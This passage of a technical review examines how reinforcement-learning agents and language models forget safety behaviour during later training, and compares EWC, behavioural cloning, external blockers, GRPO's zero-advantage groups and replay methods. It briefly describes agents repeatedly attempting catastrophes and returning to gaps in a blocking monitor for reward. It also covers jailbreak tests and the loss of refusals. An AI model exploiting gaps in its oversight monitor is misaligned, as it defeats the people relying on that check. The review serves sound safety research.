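Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits whose pixels they scrambled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the old task better but left too little freedom to learn the new one. EWC preserved the old task and still let the network learn the new one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated such tests in a paper with the same title and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly slows learning of new tasks.

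The researchers then trained a DQN agent on ten Atari games in random order and returned to earlier games during training. They capped the score for each game at 1, the human level, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games, though it did not match ten separately trained networks. The agent also had a short-term replay buffer for each game and a few game-specific weights. Another test suggested that EWC wrongly treats some weights as unimportant. Noise added only in directions that were irrelevant according to F lowered the score as much as noise shaped to the changes that EWC allows.

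This weakness may be worse for rare dangers. F averages squared gradients over samples, so a weight that matters only in rare states gets little protection. If trucks appear in one sample out of 1,000, a weight with a gradient of 1 when a truck is present and 0 otherwise gets an F of 0.001. A weight with a gradient of only 0.1 in every state gets 0.01, ten times the protection. Computing F from stored danger states would correct this.

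The penalty is also weakest when a policy is most confident in avoiding a danger. For the two-action policy described earlier, with score z and probability p of the dangerous action, F for z is p(1 − p). That is 0.21 when p is 0.3, but about a billionth when p is one in a billion. If z is treated as a weight and λ is 400, the value in the Atari experiments, then moving z by 20 units adds a penalty of only 0.00008, yet it is enough to raise p from one in a billion to about 0.3.

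### Anchoring behaviour instead of weights

A penalty on the policy's output avoids this problem. Let π* be an earlier policy that handled a danger well and π the current one. The penalty in a state *s* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(s) = Σₐ π*(a | s) log [π*(a | s) / π(a | s)],

which is zero when the two policies agree. If π* gave the dangerous action a probability of one in a billion and π gives it 0.3, the penalty is about 0.36. It pushes the score z down in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, whether or not the agent tries the action.

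The states to which the penalty is applied matter as much as its formula. Wołczyk and colleagues' version of behavioural cloning applies it to stored states from earlier training. Kickstarting applies it to the states that the current policy visits, so it needs no store, but it doesn't directly protect the agent in dangerous states it has stopped visiting.

### Fine-tuned agents lose skills they have not yet used

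Wołczyk and colleagues studied agents that start with useful skills and then train on a larger task. They divided the task's states into CLOSE, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR, which it reaches only after getting through CLOSE. An agent may begin fine-tuning with good behaviour in FAR, lose it while practising in CLOSE, and have to relearn it when it reaches FAR.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The agent already knew the last two tasks, but during fine-tuning it lost both skills while learning the first two. Overall, it did no better than an agent trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, the agent completed all four stages 80% of the time. When the researchers put the familiar tasks first, the agent did not forget them. This supports their explanation,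 since the agent then practised its old skills from the beginning.

Agents forgot more when the known tasks came later. The researchers placed one to four unfamiliar tasks before the two known ones and measured how much prior training sped up learning. On this scale, 0 means no faster than learning from scratch and 1 is the maximum. For pushing around the wall, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.18 after one new task and 0.00 after four. EWC's score fell from 0.88 to 0.62, while behavioural cloning stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. Storing only 100 states was enough to keep good performance, although the agent lost more of its old skills at first than with a larger store.

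The ranking was different in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each run. The starting policy had learned to imitate a rule-based program and scored about 5,200, but it rarely left the first level. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games after further training:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
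| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Kickstarting worked best here because the starting policy already imitated an expert fairly well in the states it visited. It failed in the robot tasks and in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the starting policy could handle only the later stages and kickstarting pulled the agent towards useless behaviour in the early ones. Even in NetHack, it struggled to preserve the ability to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle found deeper in the dungeon, because the agent's own games at first contained no Sokoban levels. Behavioural cloning used the expert's games to rehearse those levels throughout training.

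A rare danger resembles the Sokoban level more than the first floor of the dungeon, so behavioural cloning on stored danger states looks like the better protection. However, the study measured skills and scores, not catastrophes. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that any such penalty can hold back an agent whose old policy was poor, as when a car anchored to the way it braked as a beginner has trouble learning to brake better.

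### A safety limit that outlasts a change of task

Coursey and colleagues tested whether agents remember safety limits while their circumstances change. Their first robot, a simulated half-cheetah, earned reward for running fast but was penalised whenever it exceeded about 3.2 metres per second. Over eight stages of a million steps each, it alternated between an intact body and one missing a front or back leg. A four-legged ant followed a similar schedule. In the last environment, a robot arm closed a faucet, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated the sequence, while trying not to tip over a coffee mug.

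The researchers compared PPO with safe methods that limit cost, continual methods that protect old knowledge, and two combinations of their own. Safe EWC adds EWC to PPO and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC, or CF-EWC, leaves the reward alone and changes how it computes F, dividing each sample's contribution by one plus its cost. Weights that mattered during unsafe behaviour then get weaker springs. The half-cheetah results, averaged over five runs, were:

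| Method | Type | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Neither | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | Safe | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | Safe | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | Safe | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | Continual | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replay | Continual | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | Both | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| CF-EWC | Both | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

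Forgetting is the share of the reward gained on a body type that the agent loses between leaving that body type and returning to it. CPO, which limits the expected cost of each policy update, kept costs low but forgot more than half of its gains. CPPO-PID, which uses the controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues, forgot no more than plain PPO. EWC alone didn't reduce forgetting here either. The replay agent's cost was low mostly because it never learned to run fast.

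Safe EWC had the lowest cost, but its advantage over CPO and CPPO-PID was smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage was clearer on the ant, where Safe EWC's cost was 312 and the next best method's was 801. Coursey and colleagues did not test PPO with the reward penalty but without EWC, so the penalty alone may explain most of the improvement, since EWC without it left costs high.

CF-EWC did not make the agent safe, partly because of its design. Nothing in its reward discouraged speeding, so the policy learned to break the limit on each new body and never learned a safety rule that CF-EWC could preserve. The changed F could only make some old weights easier to overwrite, without indicating which behaviour should replace the old one. The speed cost was also either 0 or 1, so even a violation kept half its influence on F. In the mug task, where the cost was the mug's tilt in degrees,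 a fully tipped mug kept only 1/91 of its influence, but CF-EWC's total cost was still about 126,000, compared with 130,000 for ordinary EWC and 112,000 for PPO.

The researchers also tried adding the cost penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. The results matched PPO with EWC to the last digit, as we would expect if the penalty had no gradient with respect to the weights and so never affected an update.

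The mug task is the clearest example of a safety limit failing after a change. CPO's violations jumped when the task switched from the faucet to the button, and jumped again when the button task came up a second time, even though the mug rule had not changed. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with CPO's 85%, and an arm that rarely completes its task has fewer chances to knock over a mug.

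These experiments test memory under changing conditions more than memory of rare dangers. A running robot is always close to its speed limit, so its data keeps including examples of speeding, unlike a good driver's data, where crashes disappear.

### A blocker trained on four hours of human judgment

*Trial without Error* uses a separate network, the Blocker, to keep recognizing dangers even if the agent forgets them. The Blocker changes the agent's actions, whereas the danger model in intrinsic fear changes the agent's reward.

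A person first watches the agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent chooses a catastrophic action, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. The system records each state and action, and whether the person intervened. After about four hours, the researchers train a model called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions. They first set its threshold low, so that it blocks too much, then raise it until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker then replaces the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

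The Blocker stops learning at that point, so later experience can't degrade it. The agent goes on learning, and in Pong it kept attempting catastrophes. It received a penalty for each blocked attempt, which put the danger back into its training data without a catastrophe.

The agent had no catastrophes in Pong, where it had to keep out of the forbidden zone described earlier, or in Space Invaders, where it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The Blocker made mistakes in situations missing from its training data. Wrong labels also caused errors. After an early version failed, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting its data and retrained it, which cut deaths by a factor of 20.

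Because the Blocker is separate from the agent, it can protect agents other than the one it learned from. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by a double DQN agent, A3C agents with different networks, and an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But Pong's danger is unusually simple, and the researchers deliberately excluded catastrophes caused by mistakes made hundreds of frames earlier, which a last-moment block can't prevent.

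### Danger data are cheapest at the start

The human time needed to train a Blocker is

C = t × ρ × N,

where *t* is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples required. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. That makes 19,920 observations and about 15,900 seconds, or a little over four hours.

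The ratio was this low because an untrained agent constantly tried to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from the trained agent would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. The extra observations would teach the Blocker almost nothing, since nearly all of them would be safe.

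A designer should therefore collect and label danger data, fill any catastrophe buffer and gather states for behavioural cloning while the agent is still bad at avoiding danger. In the real world, the agent is also most likely to cause harm at this stage, so early training needs either a simulator or a person who can intervene in time.

Early data can't cover dangers that only a skilled agent reaches. *Trial without Error* gives the example of falling off ledges in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need about two and a half years to watch them all. The researchers suggest training an agent to seek out catastrophes, which lowers ρ, the ratio of all frames to catastrophic ones. They also suggest calling the person back only when the agent is about to enter unfamiliar territory, which works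 only if the system reliably recognizes what is unfamiliar.

### Needs and failures compared

| Approach | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | A checkpoint that tests have shown to be safe | Keeps remaining errors and cannot adapt |
| EWC | Old weights, an importance value for each, and a time to record them | Gives little protection to weights that matter only in rare states; can slow new learning |
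| Behavioural cloning | Stored danger states and an old policy that handles them well | Preserves the old policy's mistakes and may miss dangers outside the store |
| Kickstarting | The old policy | Gives no direct protection in states the agent has stopped visiting |
| Outside blocker | Labelled examples, catastrophes that a late intervention can avert, and a check on every action | Lets through dangers it does not recognize; the agent may be unsafe without it |

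Freezing is the natural choice for an agent that has finished learning and works in stable conditions, because it has no drawback there and prevents forgetting entirely. If the agent must keep learning, the blocker has an advantage over the penalties because its protection doesn't depend on balancing a safety term against reward. A penalty only discourages forgetting, and a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

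With a blocker in place, a catastrophe happens only when the agent forgets a danger and the blocker misses the resulting attempt. If the Pong agent attempts 0.012 catastrophes per episode and a blocker misses 1% of them at random, one gets through about every 8,300 episodes. Real misses are not random, because an agent that finds a gap in the blocker and gets reward from it will return to it. The rate of blocked attempts is therefore worth monitoring as well as the rate of catastrophes, because a rise in attempts is an early sign that the agent's avoidance is weakening while the blocker is still catching them.

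## Language models: safe behaviour that later training no longer rehearses

The agents described so far mostly learned from scratch in games and simulators. A large language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and its developer then trains it further in stages. One stage may teach it to refuse requests for help with crimes, and a later one may reward it for solving mathematics problems. If the later stage contains no harmful requests, the model gets no practice at refusing them. Under a common form of reinforcement learning, the model can also miss this practice even when harmful requests stay in the training data.

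### Eight safe answers and no update

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a rollout method that adapts PPO to language models. For each prompt, the text that the model has to respond to, the model samples a group of answers, often eight. A checker gives each answer a reward *r*, and the algorithm computes the answer's advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the prompt is a harmful request, and a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one 0:

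| Safe answers out of 8 | Advantage of each safe answer | Advantage of each unsafe answer | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none sampled | 0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0 | none sampled | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses a result from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). With rewards of 0 and 1, the update points from the unsafe answers towards the safe ones, and its size is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G when *k* of the G answers are safe. When all the rewards are equal, the advantage formula divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the result to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. So if the model refuses a harmful request in all eight answers, those refusals have no effect on its weights.

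Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group contains both kinds of answer. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability *p*, the chance is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight, this is 57% when *p* is 0.9, 7.7% when it is 0.99 and 0.8% when it is 0.999. The push against a dangerous action weakens under any rollout method as the action becomes rare, but here most groups then provide no push at all.

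Keeping harmful prompts in the training data still helps, because as safe behaviour weakens, some groups of answers again mix safe and unsafe ones. With 1,000 such prompts, one pass gives about 77 mixed groups if 1% of answers are unsafe, but only about one if 0.01% are. The rate of unsafe answers should therefore settle where the corrections from mixed groups balance the drift caused by training on other prompts.

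A model that has lost the habit is in a worse position. If it answers a prompt safely only 1% of the time, the chance of a mixed group is again 7.7%, but nearly all the other groups are uniformly unsafe. GRPO treats these exactly like uniformly safe groups, so the model isn't penalised for them, whereas a game agent that forgets a danger is penalised each time it fails. Chen and colleagues applied GRPO to several reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and found that half the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. Those models had yet to learn safe behaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that has forgotten it.

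The advantage is zero only if the rewards are exactly equal. Some developers use a reward model that gives finer scores, so four refusals might score 0.91 and four others 0.93. The standard deviation is then 0.01 and the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for four unsafe and four safe answers. In this case the model keeps training on the harmful prompt, but it learns only to prefer one style of refusal over another.

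### Pipelines that skip the prompts the model has mastered

Uniform groups waste computation, so some training pipelines remove them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes Dynamic Sampling, a part of the DAPO algorithm that detects groups with no variation in reward and samples again. An all-safe group produces no gradient, so removing it loses none, but other prompts take its place in the batch. All the updates then come from prompts on which the model's answers still earn different rewards, and these updates change weights that the refusals also use.

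A penalty for moving away from a reference model would still act on a group whose responses are all safe. If the reference were the safety-trained model, the penalty could preserve the safe behaviour, much like the penalties on a policy's output in the last section. But developers often leave it out. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ARPO*, dropped it to avoid needing a reference model.

Developers may not notice that the model has stopped practising safe behaviour. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss and accuracy curves look stable while groups with uniform rewards contribute nothing to the updates.

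### Refusals before and after further training

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to refusals that later training doesn't practise. They used GRPO to train two language models, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained the models further on either school mathematics problems or general instructions. Both kinds of further training made the models less safe on standard tests of harmful requests.

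When the mathematics training was repeated with five models and many settings, the further a model's outputs moved from those of its safety-trained version, the more safety reward it lost. Larger models lost less. Helpfulness also fell, and nearly collapsed at the largest shifts, so the results at the most extreme settings reflect general damage as well as lost refusals.

A similar experiment on skills shows the forgetting more clearly. A model trained with GRPO on mathematics scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. After fine-tuning on code, its mathematics score fell to 42.3%, while its coding score rose from 57.1% to 62.5%.

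Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that the first stage of training should prepare a model for such changes. Their method, FRPO, replaces the average reward for a prompt with

−λ log(average of e^(−r/λ)),

which gives extra weight to the worst answers. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, and another earns 0.9 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth. The second has the higher average, 0.81. With λ at 0.2, however, it scores only 0.44, and the first still scores 0.8. The method therefore favours consistent behaviour, which should survive a small shift in the policy. With λ at 2, the mathematics model kept 64.5% after the code training, and its coding score was 62.4%. FRPO also preserved refusals better than GRPO did. It doesn't make the model practise them later, though, because it changes only the first stage.

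None of the studies described here separates forgetting during later reinforcement learning from the effect of a reward that favours unsafe behaviour. The mathematics problems offer no reward for unsafe answers, so a conflict between rewards can't explain the loss of safety there. But that fine-tuning was supervised, so the model learned to reproduce given answers and didn't explore its own. Sabbaghi and colleagues also ran a second stage with GRPO, and safety declined again, but the reward in that stage was for helpfulness. Models that kept less of their safety became slightly more helpful, as one would expect if the reward favoured complying with requests that the model should refuse.

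Reinforcement learning may also disturb old behaviour less than supervised training does. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety training by reinforcement learning preserved reasoning ability better than supervised safety training did, and suggests that it causes less forgetting. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in the model Qwen3-8B. Supervised training on a set of safety examples cut its score on a competition mathematics test from 60% to 46%, while reinforcement learning left it at 60%. In tests by Chen and colleagues, however, GRPO safety training lowered another model's average reasoning score from 67.7% to 63.3%, about as much as several supervised methods did. These studies measured how much reasoning ability models lost during later safety training, which is the reverse of losing safe behaviour during later training on other tasks.

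A model that has stopped refusing may still recognize the danger. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained simple classifiers to estimate a model's inclination to refuse from its internal activity at each point in its output. Many poorly aligned reasoning models identified harmful prompts correctly and stayed strongly inclined to refuse while they reasoned, but the inclination dropped sharply in the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) before the answer. The paper describes this as suppression. Training on only 1.7% of the usual safety data repaired the models about as well as full safety training would have. Such quick repair would be expected if the knowledge had survived, like the rapid relearning in early studies of forgetting. But the study didn't follow the same models from safe to unsafe, so it doesn't show whether they ever refused reliably.

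### Self-ReSET: practice from the model's own unsafe reasoning

Self-ReSET is a replay method for reasoning models. During training, a separate guard model labels each token of the trained model's reasoning as safe or unsafe. If two consecutive tokens are unsafe, the algorithm cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the prompt with everything up to that point. In later steps, the trained model must continue from this prefix. It earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and, for a harmless request, also helpful.

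This is a restart from a danger state. Such restarts are easy with language models because, when a model answers a single prompt, its state is just the text so far.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with DAPO alone and with RECAP, which trains recovery from a fixed set of unsafe prefixes prepared in advance. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns show the share of safe answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training:

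| Training | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress | Harmless requests answered | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 48.9% | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 62.7% | 98.5% | 60.0% |
| RECAP | 80.2% | 62.5% | 96.2% | 62.1% |
| Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 77.2% | 96.4% | 62.3% |

The gains were smaller on plainly worded harmful requests. On one such test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.1% with Self-ReSET and 86.1% with DAPO. But when the researchers made that model continue from the first 50 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning, it recovered 74.8% of the time after Self-ReSET and 31.3% after DAPO.

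Starting from unsafe reasoning also avoids the zero-advantage problem. Zhang and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt and ignore groups in which all rewards are equal. If the model recovers from a prefix 74.8% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed only about 1% of the time, so almost every group produces an update. If a model that is safe 99% of the time started from the prompt alone, all 16 answers would be safe in 85% of groups, and those groups would be ignored.

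The store does not keep old dangers for long, however. It holds up to 256 prefixes and evicts the oldest first, because Zhang and colleagues want it to match the current model's mistakes. Eviction would stop if the model stopped making mistakes, but each prefix is presumably also removed when it is drawn. Training draws from the store first and uses ordinary prompts only when it is empty, which could never happen if drawn prefixes stayed in it. At 64 prompts per step, a full store would then last four steps. Attempts that start from a stored prefix never add new ones, even if they fail. So when the model stops producing a kind of unsafe reasoning, that danger soon leaves the store. The robot's unsafe buffer, by contrast, filled 80% of every batch however rarely the robot fell.

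Some dangers never enter the store because the guard model misses them. In a test on 2,935 truncated pieces of reasoning, 94.2% of its alarms were correct, but it missed 904 of the unsafe pieces, or about 35%.

In their main runs, Zhang and colleagues made only three passes over 3,000 prompts, and they did not go on to train the models without safety prompts. Their results show that practising recovery makes a model safer, but not how long the improvement lasts.

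### Failure replay that retires a task

In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) keep the weights of their language-model agents fixed. The agents improve through a written playbook of advice, which another model edits after reviewing failures. They can still forget, because an edit that fixes one problem can overwrite advice that solved another. The method also keeps a store of tasks, with an explicit rule for when to remove one.

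A task enters the store when the agent fails it. The full system trains on batches of three tasks, one of them from the store. A task leaves after a set number of consecutive passes, or after a set number of consecutive failures, which suggest that it may be too hard for the current playbook.

Taking replay out of the full system lowered the score in six of eight comparisons. The largest drop, on a web research test, was from 51.3% to 33.3%. Adding replay to a simpler system also helped in six of eight comparisons. With replay, the agents often failed tasks they had solved within the last few checkpoints, but usually solved them again later.

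Retirement is meant to stop practice on tasks the agent seems to have mastered. If a task retires after three passes in a row, an agent that still fails it 20% of the time has a 51% chance of retiring it in its first three tries. An agent will nearly always pass a task that tests a rare danger, so the task would retire almost at once and return only if the agent failed it again in ordinary sampling. Removing tasks that the agent fails every time is also risky for safety, because it ends practice on the dangers the agent never handles correctly. The study included no safety-failure tasks, so it doesn't show how much either kind of removal would affect safety.

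Lu and colleagues instead store successes. Their agent learns to operate computer programs by looking at the screen, with eight attempts per task. If all eight fail, the algorithm replaces one with a stored success on the same task. The stored success then has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a group that would have produced no update now produces one. By the end of training, the average reward was 0.75 with the store and 0.65 without it. A stored refusal could likewise produce an update for a model that had stopped refusing a prompt altogether, as long as the refusal was still in the store. But the method adds nothing to groups in which every attempt succeeds, so it can help a model relearn a habit but doesn't help preserve it.

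Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a supervised term for every harmful prompt, which raises the probability of a prepared safe answer. The term has a gradient even if all the sampled answers are safe, so prompts the model already handles well keep affecting the weights. Removing the term raised Qwen3-8B's average error, which counts both unsafe answers and needless refusals, from 1.88% to 4.68%. The method needs no store of past failures, but it works only while the harmful prompts remain in training, and Chen and colleagues did not test what happens once they are removed.

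### Where the comparison with game agents breaks down

A game agent learns about a cliff by falling off it, but a language model learns about poisons and fraud from text before its safety training begins. It can refuse kinds of requests that were absent from that training. Later training may weaken the link between recognizing a danger and responding safely, so the model may still recognize dangers in requests that it no longer refuses.

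The developer also controls which prompts the model sees. Even if the model always refuses, the developer can give it 1,000 harmful prompts in every pass, or in a test after every stage, without hurting anyone. This makes lost refusals much easier to detect and repair. It helps less with dangers the developer has not thought of, or with situations an agent reaches only after many steps of a task.

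Because the developer controls a language model's training data, a failure does not automatically put the danger back into that data. A model in a mathematics-only stage sees no harmful requests, so its refusals can weaken without any failures in training to correct them. If it later gives a user a dangerous answer, the model does not change unless the developer notices the answer and adds it to training. Without safety prompts, the model is therefore more likely to lose its refusals and not relearn them. It would repeat the cycle of forgetting and relearning only if those prompts returned.
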